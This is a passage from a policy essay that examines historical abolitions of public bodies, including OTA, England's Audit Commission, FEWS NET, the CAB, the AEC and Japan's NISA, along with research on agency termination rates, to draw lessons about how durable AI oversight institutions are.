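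Bremer had reasons for both orders. The first cited the party's abuses and the threat that its surviving networks posed to coalition troops. He expected it to affect about 20,000 people, or roughly 1% of party members. In a 2007 New York Times article, he argued that the army had already dissolved itself, since the conscripts had gone home and looters had stripped the barracks. Recalling it would have brought back its largely Sunni officers, which Shia and Kurdish leaders might have taken as a sign that the old regime was returning.

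The losses were much larger than he expected. James Pfiffner, a political scientist, estimated in *US Blunders in Iraq* (2010) that the first order removed 85,000 to 100,000 people from their jobs, including about 40,000 schoolteachers. The second dismissed about 385,000 members of the armed forces. Some of the officers later joined the insurgency.

It's hard to say how much of the later disorder the orders caused. Looters had gutted most of Baghdad's ministry buildings in April, before Bremer arrived, and the army had gone home and would have been hard to reassemble. But a more limited purge was possible, and Britain's Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that purging only the top three ranks of the party, rather than the top four, would probably have done far less damage.

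The authority began to correct itself fairly quickly. In June 2003, after protests by unemployed soldiers, it announced monthly payments to them. It started recruiting a new army that summer, and the first battalion finished training in October. In April 2004, Bremer announced changes to bring back teachers who had been party members in name only. That month, a battalion of the new army refused to join the fighting in Fallujah.

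Iraq eventually rebuilt a large army, but its quality was doubtful. When Islamic State fighters attacked Mosul in June 2014, several Iraqi divisions collapsed within days, although they greatly outnumbered the attackers. Corruption and sectarian appointments in the intervening years caused much of this, so the collapse can't be blamed only on the 2003 decision to disband the old army. The old army is also a poor standard of comparison, because it disintegrated during the invasion.

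The coalition and its Iraqi allies wanted to destroy the army as an institution because it had kept Saddam in power. They seem to have accepted the loss of civil servants' skills as a side effect. Order Number 1 allowed case-by-case exceptions, which suggests that its drafters knew they would lose some people they needed. They misjudged how many, and then handed the exceptions to a commission of Iraqi politicians who had their own reasons to keep rivals out. The commission's successor was still disqualifying candidates before the 2010 election.

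### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members felt outmatched by the executive branch on technical questions. The office studied subjects such as missile defence, genetic testing and nuclear waste, usually over a year or two, and set out policy options without recommending one. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work.

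Despite the bipartisan board, some Republicans had suspected since the 1970s that the office served Democrats, and its sceptical studies of Ronald Reagan's plan for defence against nuclear missiles deepened that suspicion. Members of Congress also complained that reports arrived too late to affect legislation. There was little popular resentment of the office, since hardly anyone outside Washington had heard of it, but it belonged to Congress, and voters were angry at Congress.

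Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and their leaders wanted to start with Congress. They cut committee staff by a third and looked for an agency to close completely. They argued that the office duplicated work available from universities, the National Academies and other congressional agencies, and that Congress had to share in the sacrifices it was asking of others. The House voted in June 1995 to keep a smaller version, but the Senate refused to fund it, and the office closed at the end of September.

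Closing it saved about $22 million a year, a very small part of even Congress's own budget. About 140 permanent staff lost their jobs. The office's reports, around 750 in all, survived because former staff and universities kept copies available, but Congress could no longer order new ones.

Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the standard history, casts doubt on the idea that Republicans punished the office for bias. In Bimber's account, the office had worked hard at neutrality and largely achieved it. But neutral advice gave no party or committee a strong reason to defend the office when Republican leaders needed something to cut from the budget. On this reading, the leaders knew that they were giving up technical advice and thought they could get enough of it elsewhere. A few were probably glad to see it go, but the office could have been cut without any hostility.

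This case shows most clearly how slowly a function can return when the need for it is never urgent. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could have reopened the office at any time by funding it. Supporters tried repeatedly and failed, most recently in 2019, when the House approved $6 million for a restart but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

Technology assessment gradually resumed at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO did a trial assessment of the use of biometrics at the border in 2002 and began doing assessments regularly in 2008. In January 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team of about 50 people, which then grew considerably. Later that year the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional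 Research Service instead of reviving the old office, so the partial replacement had become an argument against restoring the original.

That may have been reasonable, since the GAO is larger, better protected and less dependent on a single small budget line, and a separate office could be closed again just as easily. But for more than twenty years, as the commercial internet, social media and modern machine learning grew, Congress had no team of comparable size devoted to explaining new technology to it.

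### The Audit Commission, from 2010

England's Audit Commission started work in 1983 under Margaret Thatcher's government. It appointed the auditors of councils, police bodies and much of the National Health Service, set their fees and checked their work. Its own staff did most of the audits, and private firms did the rest.

Under the Labour governments after 1997, the commission also became an inspector. It gave councils overall performance ratings, which newspapers turned into league tables, and councils had to assign staff to prepare for its visits. Many councillors of all parties resented this, and much of their resentment was reasonable. The commission now combined a dull job that nearly everyone accepted with an intrusive one that many disliked.

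The Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition took office in May 2010 and scrapped the latest inspection scheme in June. In August Eric Pickles, the minister for local government, announced that he would abolish the commission too. He said it had become a tool of central government instead of the taxpayer's watchdog, criticised its spending on itself and promised that abolishing it would save £50 million a year. Councils would have to publish spending data, which members of the public would use to take over some of the scrutiny as "armchair auditors".

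Pickles intended auditing to continue. Private firms took over the commission's own audit work in 2012, and a 2014 act divided its remaining duties. A company created by the Local Government Association would appoint auditors for most councils, the National Audit Office would write the code the auditors followed, and accounting regulators would monitor quality. The commission closed on 31 March 2015, and nobody took over responsibility for making sure the whole system worked.

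For three years the new arrangement seemed to work. Most councils still published audited accounts on time, partly because contracts the commission had negotiated covered audits up to 2017–18. The share of local audits finished by the deadline then collapsed, according to the National Audit Office and the body that appoints auditors:

| Financial year | Audits finished on time |
| --- | --- |
| 2017–18 | 87% |
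| 2018–19 | 57% |
| 2019–20 | 45% |
| 2020–21 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | 1% |

By September 2023 auditors were late with more than 900 opinions. The government eventually set legal cut-off dates, and auditors met them by issuing hundreds of disclaimers, formal statements that they could not reach an opinion. In November 2024 the head of the National Audit Office declined to give an opinion on the consolidated accounts of the whole British public sector for 2022–23, because so much reliable data from councils was missing.

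The abolition was only one cause. Regulators demanded more work from auditors after the construction company Carillion failed in 2018, the government had brought the deadline forward by two months, and the pandemic disrupted audits. Fees had also fallen sharply, which made the work unattractive to the few firms able to do it. A surviving commission would have faced the same pressures, but it could have raised fees, moved its own auditors to the worst backlogs or warned ministers early. Nobody in the divided system had the power to do all of this. Sir Tony Redmond's 2020 review for the government identified the lack of a coordinating body as a central weakness and recommended creating one.

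The government first rejected that recommendation, then tried to give the coordinating job to a planned accounting regulator. In December 2024 a Labour government announced a Local Audit Office, which would appoint auditors, set standards and eventually employ some auditors itself. It put the plan into a bill in July 2025, more than ten years after the commission closed. The new office would be rather like the commission, but without the inspections.

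Here the inspections were the target, and timely audit was lost by accident. That should worry anyone designing AI oversight, because Pickles's department had a plan for every formal duty but failed to replace the ability to notice that the parts no longer fitted together. The damage took years to appear, and by then Pickles had left office.

### FEWS NET, 2025

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) began in 1985, after famine in Ethiopia and Sudan killed hundreds of thousands of people. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for it, and a contractor, Chemonics, ran much of it. Analysts combined satellite data on rainfall and crops with food prices, reports of fighting and local knowledge. They estimated how many people in about 30 countries would need food aid in the coming months, and aid agencies used the estimates to ship food before people began to starve.

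The resented institution here was USAID, along with foreign aid more generally. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development assistance. The order described the aid system as out of line with American interests and often hostile to American values. Trump's adviser Elon Musk attacked USAID much more harshly, and officials soon began dismantling it.

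FEWS NET stopped within days, because the State Department told contractors to halt work unless they had an exemption. By the end of January, with Sudan in the middle of a famine, its website was offline, including the archive of past reports. Officials exempted life-saving aid, but an information service didn't clearly qualify because it doesn't hand out food itself.

The UN's World Food Programme and the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, an international system that judges whether an area is in famine, continued to publish hunger assessments. But both had used FEWS NET as a source and as a check on their own conclusions. FEWS NET was also more independent of affected countries' governments, which sometimes try to delay or block a finding of famine.

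The service began to return in mid-2025, about five months after it closed, and gradually resumed its reports. FEWS NET survived USAID, the agency that had created it. USAID stopped operating as a separate agency on 1 July, and the State Department took over its remaining programmes. The missing months of analysis are harder to recover because, although satellites kept recording rainfall, nobody can go back and interview traders about market prices during those months.

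In December 2024 the network warned of famine in northern Gaza, then withdrew the warning at USAID's request after the American ambassador to Israel publicly disputed its population figures. But that happened under President Joe Biden, and the order to stop all aid a month later did not mention the network. The network returned under the same administration that had closed it, which is fairly good evidence that it was never a target. The closure looks most like an accident, caused by an order that stopped everything first and left the exceptions to be sorted out afterwards. A defender of the order could call it an accepted loss, since anyone who halts thousands of programmes at once knows that some of them will be valuable.

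### How long rebuilding took

The table gives the time from closure to the first partial return of each function, and then to something closer to the original.

| Institution | First partial return | Fuller return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Resources Planning Board | 5 weeks, for public works programmes | 2½ years for economic advice, never for combined resource surveys |
| Iraqi army | 5 months, for one trained battalion | Several years for numbers, disputed for quality |
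| Office of Technology Assessment | 7 years, for a trial at the GAO | 23 years, for a dedicated team |
| Audit Commission | No gap in formal duties | Successor announced after nearly 10 years |
| FEWS NET | About 5 months | Gradual, with a permanent gap in the record |

These figures are rough, because every row depends on a judgement about what counts as "comparable quality". Technology assessment took seven years to rebuild if the GAO's 2002 trial was an adequate substitute, but it still hasn't been rebuilt if only a separate office counts.

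Whether somebody with power needed the work every month is a better guide to how long a function stayed lost than what its abolishers intended. Roosevelt's budget officials needed construction plans and the coalition needed soldiers, whereas a member of Congress could vote on a technology bill without an assessment and might never notice the difference. Short-range forecasting recovered faster than long-range forecasting after 1989 for much the same reason. The abolishers' intentions were a poor guide because Congress tried hardest to kill planning in 1943, yet some of it returned soonest, while ministers meant to keep local audit, yet it deteriorated for years.

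Restoring a lost function was also easier when its people and data were still available. When FEWS NET restarted, many of its analysts had been out of work for only a few months and its methods were still current. The GAO had to build its expertise over many years, because most of OTA's staff had long since moved on. In AI model testing, even a one-year gap could make restarting much harder, since the models, the tests and the people who understand them all change so quickly.

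These five cases can't show how often useful work disappears when a government closes an institution, because this section includes only cases where something was lost. When another department takes over a body's duties smoothly, the closure leaves little record beyond a reorganisation order. A collection of famous losses would therefore look much the same whether such losses followed one closure in two or one in a hundred. Estimating the rate would require starting from a full list of public bodies and tracking all of them, including those that nobody missed.

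## When did the useful functions survive the fall of the institution?

Legislatures have also abolished discredited institutions without losing the safety work connected with them. The United States split up its nuclear agency in 1974 and phased out its airline regulator between 1978 and 1985, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The airline case matters most for AI oversight because critics complained of too much regulation, whereas critics in the two nuclear cases complained mainly of too little, a complaint that seldom threatens safety regulation itself.

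### The Civil Aeronautics Board

For four decades, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge (Library of Congress, 2022). Critics thought it protected established airlines from competition at the expense of passengers. *Airline Deregulation at 40* (2018), from the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, describes an "inefficient, stagnant network" that kept millions of middle-class Americans from flying. Criticism of the board extended beyond people who disliked government. Senators from both parties sponsored the deregulation bill, the Democratic president Jimmy Carter signed it in October 1978, and the board's chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, had argued for it. Opponents of deregulation included major airlines, unions and safety advocates, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's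 *Deregulation and Its Consequences*.

By then the board had little to do with safety. In 1958 Congress had given responsibility for writing safety rules to a new agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1966 it moved accident investigation from the board to the new National Transportation Safety Board, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Civil Aeronautics Board*. Congress could therefore close the board without moving any safety inspectors. The separation wasn't quite complete, because some FAA rules relied on the board's classification of airlines. The FAA issued a stopgap regulation for this in December 1978 and was still extending it in January 1985.

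The U.S. Congress also wanted the safety work to continue. The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* stated that deregulation should result in "no diminution" of the existing standard of safety. It required the transportation secretary to report every year on accidents, violations and the number of inspectors needed, and to review all the safety rules for airlines by July 1979.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started preparing before the Airline Deregulation Act passed. It expected commuter airlines, which flew small planes on short routes, to change the most, so it rewrote their safety rules in just over 13 months and made them much stricter. In March 1979 it ordered more inspections of these airlines and larger fines for serious violations. American Airlines paid a $500,000 fine. The FAA's *The Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act on the Level of Air* (1980) describes these measures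 and the agency's request to raise the maximum fine per violation from $1,000 to $25,000. Safety regulation became stricter on paper while Congress was ending the regulation of fares. Supporters of deregulation probably had a selfish reason to welcome this, since a series of crashes could have discredited their reform.

### The consumer rules that nearly lapsed

The board did other useful work. Its rules made airlines pay for lost baggage, compensate passengers bumped from overbooked flights, provide non-smoking seats and stop discriminating against disabled people. It also checked whether new airlines were financially sound, and in 1983 it received more than 8,000 complaints from passengers. The 1978 act set a date for closing the board but did not provide for most of this work afterward.

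The GAO noticed the gap in January 1980 and advised the board to propose a law. The board and the Department of Transportation each had a bill introduced in 1981, but neither passed. Less than seven months before the board was due to close, GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984) warned that some functions would lapse and that others might remain with no agency authorized to enforce them. The agencies still disagreed about whether the Federal Trade Commission could take over the consumer work under existing law. The Department of Transportation thought it could, but the commission thought it would need a new law. None of the agencies likely to take over the functions had worked out which rules were still worth having.

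President Ronald Reagan signed the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* on 4 October, less than three months before the board closed. Its most important provision gave the Department of Transportation every power of the board that Congress had neither ended nor assigned elsewhere. The staff, records, contracts and unspent money for each function moved with it. Existing rules stayed in force until somebody lawfully changed them, and pending cases continued. The act also directed the new managers to give "full consideration to the need for operational continuity".

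The act also protected some of the data by requiring the department to collect figures on where passengers started and ended their journeys. The National Archives holds these surveys from before and after the closure. But its file of the board's data on late flights ends in 1981, and the department didn't require airlines to report delays again until 1987, so nobody could properly reconstruct the record for the years between.

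United Airlines wanted a different arrangement, with the Justice Department taking over competition issues and the Federal Trade Commission taking over consumer issues. Its spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Airline deregulation is sending CAB, the US regulator, to the scrap heap*, that a future government would find it easier to regulate the industry again if one agency held all the remaining powers. Dividing functions can protect them from being abolished all at once, but United favoured division because it expected that to keep oversight weak.

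### Was flying still safe?

In its first yearly report, the FAA found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous in 1979. Deaths rose because of two accidents involving wide-bodied jets, but accident rates were similar to earlier years. One year is a short period for such rare events, and the FAA was partly judging its own work. GAO thought the method looked reasonable but did not check the details.

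Longer studies are more reassuring. Airlines had 6.5 accidents per million departures in the eleven years before deregulation and 3.5 in the eleven years after it. Accident rates had already been falling for decades, so the useful comparison is with the old trend. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, extended the 1955–77 trend and found that accident rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to it or slightly below it. There was still reason to worry about competition. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose studied 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones.

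The FAA, the safety regulator, did worse than the accident record suggests. Budget pressure cut the number of inspectors by about 15%, from 1,748 in 1981 to 1,494 in 1983. Meanwhile, the number of scheduled airlines grew from 250 in 1978 to 325 in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Airline Safety Inspections Inadequate, GAO Report Says*. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that the FAA had no staffing standards for determining how many inspectors it needed. The agency gave priority to certifying new airlines while existing ones were struggling to comply with the rules. It also had no system for monitoring the effects of deregulation, although the 1978 act required an annual report on them. GAO told Congress in 1987 that near mid-air collisions had increased.

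In 1985 the FAA began to correct these problems by hiring more inspectors, setting minimum standards for inspections and making existing airlines the top priority. The safety function had survived deregulation in law, but the budget cuts then took away some of its capacity just when there were more airlines to inspect. The cuts may have had nothing to do with hostility to the CAB, since the Reagan administration was cutting many domestic programmes.

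The FAA had its own conflict of interest, because its job was to promote commercial aviation as well as keep it safe. The same conflict had already brought down the country's nuclear agency. GAO found in 1986 that the FAA had difficulty balancing the two roles, but Congress left both in place until 1996, when it removed promotion from the FAA's mission after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

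The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed nuclear power and licensed the companies that used it, which one critic compared to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". Its own safety tests damaged its reputation most. In late 1970 and early 1971, its researchers heated a small model of a reactor core, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core.

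The model was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor, and it differed from real reactors in other ways, so the result didn't prove that their emergency cooling would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw its work. It had also moved money from safety research to the fast breeder reactor, a new design that it badly wanted to build. An official history from the NRC, the regulator that succeeded the AEC, concludes that the agency's hasty response made the accusation that it cared more about promotion than safety more believable.

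Other disputes added to the distrust. The AEC refused to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers, arguing that it had authority only over radiation. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC then had to abandon a plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine after geologists questioned the site. Some of the criticism was unfair. Most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity that the rules allowed in their waste water, and the AEC's regulatory staff often imposed requirements that the industry opposed.

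Those staff were already partly separate. Alice Buck, a historian at the Department of Energy, writes that in 1961 the AEC put them under a director who reported directly to the commissioners, and two years later moved them to different offices. But the same commissioners still made the final decisions on both promotion and safety.

Critics of nuclear power and President Richard Nixon both wanted to keep the regulator, but for opposite reasons. The critics wanted it to be free to be stricter. Nixon, facing an energy crisis after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. Both could support separating regulation from promotion, and Congress passed a law to do so in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and rule-making, and a new development agency took over the promotional work. Both agencies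 began operating on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

The transfer preserved most of the regulator's legal powers, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 remained in force alongside the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The regulator fared less well in the division of scientific resources. According to a U.S. Senate report, the AEC's national laboratories and large technical staff were to form the core of the development agency. The NRC got its own research office but still depended on the laboratories for many experiments.

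The NRC had a difficult start. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a large study that had found a very small risk of a serious accident. Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential inquiry concluded that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety, and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. The commission survived that criticism and efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

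It's hard to call the AEC's split a clear success for safety. It removed an obvious conflict of interest and kept the licensing work going, but the new regulator inherited most of its people and habits from the AEC. The accident at Three Mile Island might have happened with or without the split.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan had a similar conflict of interest for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the trade ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to check the agency's work. After a fatal accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999, the government tried a partial separation of oversight from promotion, but it wasn't enough. The commission moved to the prime minister's office and its staff grew from 20 to 92, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

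In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, had failed to get the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power, to build a higher seawall, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*. An inquiry by Japan's parliament blamed "regulatory capture". It found that the regulators lacked expertise, postponed rules and let companies apply them voluntarily. It called their independence from the industry and its promoters "a mockery".

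Every major party wanted a nuclear regulator, but they disagreed about how independent it should be. The governing Democratic Party proposed an agency of about 500 staff under the environment ministry. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party and its ally Komeito wanted a commission that would take no orders from a minister. *Easy Establishment of Japan's Nuclear Regulatory Agency Won't Be Permitted* (Sawada, 2012) credits them with the change from an agency to an independent commission. The Diet passed the new law in June 2012. The Liberal Democrats won back power that December, within three months of the regulator's opening, but they had helped design it and had little reason to undo it.

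The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY2012 Annual Report* describes how the authority, which opened in September 2012, took over work from several ministries. It became responsible for protection against theft and sabotage immediately, but for regulating medical and industrial radiation sources only in April 2013. By the end of March 2013, the authority had 473 staff, including 154 inspectors in 22 local offices. Most of the staff came from NISA. Keeping them avoided the long rebuilding that followed the 1995 closure of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, but it left people from a captured agency enforcing the rules against capture.

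The NRA has shown some independence since then. In July 2013 it introduced much stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, and no reactor restarted under them until August 2015. In November 2012 it set up a group of experts to examine faults under the Tsuruga plant, and twelve years later it refused to let one of the reactors there restart because it could not rule out an active fault. This was the first such refusal under the new standards. But critics have accused the NRA of giving way to the government. In February 2023 it voted four to one to approve rules that let reactors run for more than 60 years, and some commissioners complained that they had been pressured to meet a deadline.

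### Four explanations for survival

The table compares four possible reasons why useful work survived. The CAB appears twice because its consumer rules and the safety work of neighbouring agencies were in very different positions.

| | Airline safety | Airline consumer rules | AEC | NISA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint against the abolished body | Too much regulation | Too much regulation | Mostly laxity | Laxity |
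| Already separate? | Almost entirely | No | Partly | Only a second reviewer |
| Transfer written into law? | Not needed | Yes, in 1984 | Yes | Yes |
| Would users notice a loss at once? | Yes | Only some passengers | Yes | Yes |

A safety function can evidently survive even when the public complaint isn't that regulators were too lax, because airline safety oversight continued after a campaign against overregulation. But that campaign was about fares and routes, and hardly anyone was accusing the FAA of grounding too many planes. The case is therefore good evidence that a safety function can survive when people turn against a neighbouring kind of regulation, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they resent the safety function itself. The AI equivalent of the airline case would be a public that resents orders to withdraw models but doesn't object to the people who test them.

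Prior separation isn't necessary either, at least when the complaint is laxity, since Japan had very little separation. It probably helped in the airline case, where safety and the consumer rules faced the same campaign at the same time, and only the consumer rules, which were inside the board, came close to lapsing. But safety also had more attentive users. An airline can't legally fly without the FAA's approval, so it would notice within days if the agency stopped work, whereas most passengers think about baggage rules only when they lose a bag. We can't tell from this comparison which advantage mattered more.

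The nuclear cases also cannot isolate the effect of users, because companies in both countries needed a regulator's permission to build or run reactors. These cases suggest that licensing has an unexpected political advantage over voluntary testing, since a company that needs a licence needs somebody to issue it. The famine-warning network that was closed in 2025 had users who noticed immediately, but it still stopped for about five months. This suggests that such users may be better at getting a function back than at preventing its loss.

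The evidence for writing the transfer into law is more direct. GAO identified specific consumer powers that would have lapsed under the 1978 act, and the 1984 act preserved them. But a written transfer preserves legal powers much better than it preserves competence. England reassigned the Audit Commission's duties by law, and still far fewer audits were finished on time. Even the FAA, which kept all its powers, lost inspectors.

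The time allowed for closure may be a fifth explanation. Congress gave the CAB more than six years to close, which left time for two failed bills and a late rescue. Both nuclear successors were ready when the old agencies closed. By contrast, the order that stopped the famine-warning network took effect within days. But the Audit Commission also had several years' notice, so a slow closure helps only if somebody uses the time to find out what is missing.

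None of these cases shows whether a safety regulator can survive being hated for its strictness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may be a better test. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, arguing that it had been too averse to risk. The order did not abolish the commission, and its effect on safety will take years to appear.

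## How often are public bodies abolished after a change of power, and what protects them?

Several political scientists have measured how often governments abolish public bodies by tracking every body on official lists. Their counts are the best evidence on the fourth step of the argument about AI oversight, in which those who come to power remove what their predecessors built.

### The hazard rate

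A researcher who only checks which bodies from a certain year still exist can't distinguish one that closed after two years from one that closed after forty. Researchers also don't know how long bodies still open at the end of a study will last. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who outlive a trial, and they handle it by estimating a hazard rate. For public bodies, this is the probability that a body ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. A body that is still open contributes the years it has lasted so far to the estimate.

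Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the US government's official manual to list 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59%, had ended (the article gives 62%, apparently a slip). Counting each agency once for every calendar year it existed gives 6,550 agency-years, so agencies ended at an average rate of 251 ÷ 6,550, or about 3.8% a year. At a constant 3.8%, an agency's chance of lasting ten years would be (1 − 0.038)^10, or about 68%.

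This contradicted the best-known earlier work, Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman took 175 organisations that existed in US executive departments in 1923 and found that only 27, about 15%, had disappeared by 1973. But as Lewis points out, comparing two dates misses every agency that opened after the first and closed before the second. For example, the National Resources Planning Board opened in 1933 and closed in 1943, so it could not appear in Kaufman's count.

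In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (2014), Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 British bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, such as regulators, grant-givers and expert committees. They recorded 420 endings in 5,713 agency-years. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied programmes rather than agencies, using spending records for US domestic programmes set up between 1971 and 2003. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik gave their estimate as a 4% to 5% chance per year that a programme would die or "mutate" in its first decade.

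The table converts these rates into a chance of lasting ten years, on the simplifying assumption that the hazard doesn't change with age.

| Researchers | What they followed | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaufman | US organisations that existed in 1923 | 0.3% | 97% |
| Lewis | US agencies founded 1946–97 | 3.8% | 68% |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | US programmes founded 1971–2003 | 4–5% | 60–66% |
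| Greasley and Hanretty | British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 7.4% | 47% |

### What counts as a death

The British rate is probably higher partly because the British data include advisory bodies, which made up almost half of the agency-years, while Lewis left out advisory commissions. A government can close a committee of outside experts much more easily than a department with its own staff.

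Abolition rates also depend on how a study defines an agency's death. In 1995 Republicans in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. They closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its work. They also closed the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and functions moved to the third agency, the US Geological Survey, which survived. A simple count of closures would record both as deaths. Under Lewis's rule, an agency has died if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. A new name alone doesn't count, and neither does moving an agency whole into another department.

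Greasley and Hanretty used a broader definition that included mergers, splits and privatisations. They reasoned that a reputation for independence belongs to a named organisation, so outsiders have to judge the body afresh after a merger or a change of name. The US AI testing unit has had three names since 2023. Under the American rule it still counts as the same agency, unless its functions have changed enough to make it a different one, but under the British reasoning one could argue that it has already been abolished twice.

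A policy's success can even lead the government to close the agencies that carry it out. When the US government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, counts such closures as agency deaths, although the supporters of drug enforcement got a stronger agency than before. He also notes that the federal government almost always transfers a closed agency's functions to another agency, so he measured how long agency structures last, not how long their functions do.

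So American functions presumably disappear at well below 3.8% a year, at least on paper. But a transfer may weaken a function that survives it. In 1953 the new Eisenhower administration closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and moved its functions to two other agencies in the same department. The bureau had angered members of Congress with unwelcome predictions of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a survey that touched on race in Mississippi. Records of closures and transfers don't show whether the new forecasters were as willing to publish unwelcome predictions.

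### What a change of power does

In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president at its founding. Agencies spent about 46% of their years under such a president, which implies a yearly risk of roughly 4.9% in those years and 2.9% in the others. Over a four-year term, about 18% of agencies would end under a president from the other party, compared with 11% under one from the same party. These yearly and four-year figures are rough estimates that ignore other influences.

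The hazard of abolition roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency. It was highest for an agency founded when one party controlled both, once the other party had taken control of both. Lewis adds up the separate effects and gets an increase of 236%. But effects multiply in this kind of model, so his estimates imply a hazard nearly five times as high as for an agency with none of these disadvantages. Berry, Burden and Howell likewise found that programmes were more likely to end or shrink after the partisan make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created them.

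Greasley and Hanretty expected an even larger effect in Britain, because a prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what the government wants. They measured the distance on a left-right scale between the current government and the one that had founded each body, and found that it had almost no effect on the body's risk of being closed. Right-wing governments did close more bodies, but they didn't single out the ones their opponents had created. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that each party may hold back for fear that the other will retaliate later, or that bodies may adapt to a new government well enough to make closing them pointless.

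*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covers a different group of British bodies, the executive agencies, which run services for ministers. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media were paying attention. Agencies that met their performance targets were no safer than those that missed them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. These findings are compatible with Greasley and Hanretty's, because a new minister may want to make a mark even when the previous one belonged to the same party. Executive agencies are also closer to ministers than regulators are. The UK's AI Security Institute is closer still because it is part of a ministry, so neither dataset covers it.

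All of these rates are averages across public bodies, most of which never make anyone very angry. A resented AI safety regime would surely face a higher risk after a change of power, but none of these researchers measured resentment, so we can't tell from their rates how much higher. I would be wary of using 18% for a body whose abolition had been a campaign promise.

### Age and money

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that a public body's risk of abolition should start low, rise, and then fall, rather than being highest just after its founding and declining as it gains clients and allies. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from occasional bad news, such as a scandal or an accident, and closing it is expensive and hard to undo, so they wait until the bad news has accumulated. The risk later falls because the agencies that survive this period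 have mostly given politicians little reason to close them.

To test this, Carpenter and Lewis reused Lewis's data without the agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. That left 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. The risk of being abolished did rise and then fall with age, but the timing is uncertain, with a peak at about five years in the simplest estimate and about twelve in the one they preferred. When they estimated each year separately, the risk was lower in the first year than in the fifth, but the difference could fairly easily be due to chance. The British and American AI testing bodies both date from late 2023, so on either estimate they are in or approaching their riskier years.

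Carpenter and Lewis also found that budget deficits protected agencies. When the budget balance was about $100 billion better (in 1995 dollars), the hazard of abolition was roughly 50% higher. One would expect the opposite if governments closed agencies to save money. But closing an agency costs money at first, through severance pay, the transfer of programmes and concessions to its defenders, and a government short of cash may not want to pay. The result is somewhat fragile, as it weakened when they accounted for the number of new agencies founded in the same year. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that higher public debt mostly raised the risk of abolition for bodies between three and seven years old, particularly under left-wing governments, and lowered it for younger and older ones. Neither study gives much support to the idea that public bodies are usually abolished because budgets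 are tight.

### Statutes, terms and commissions

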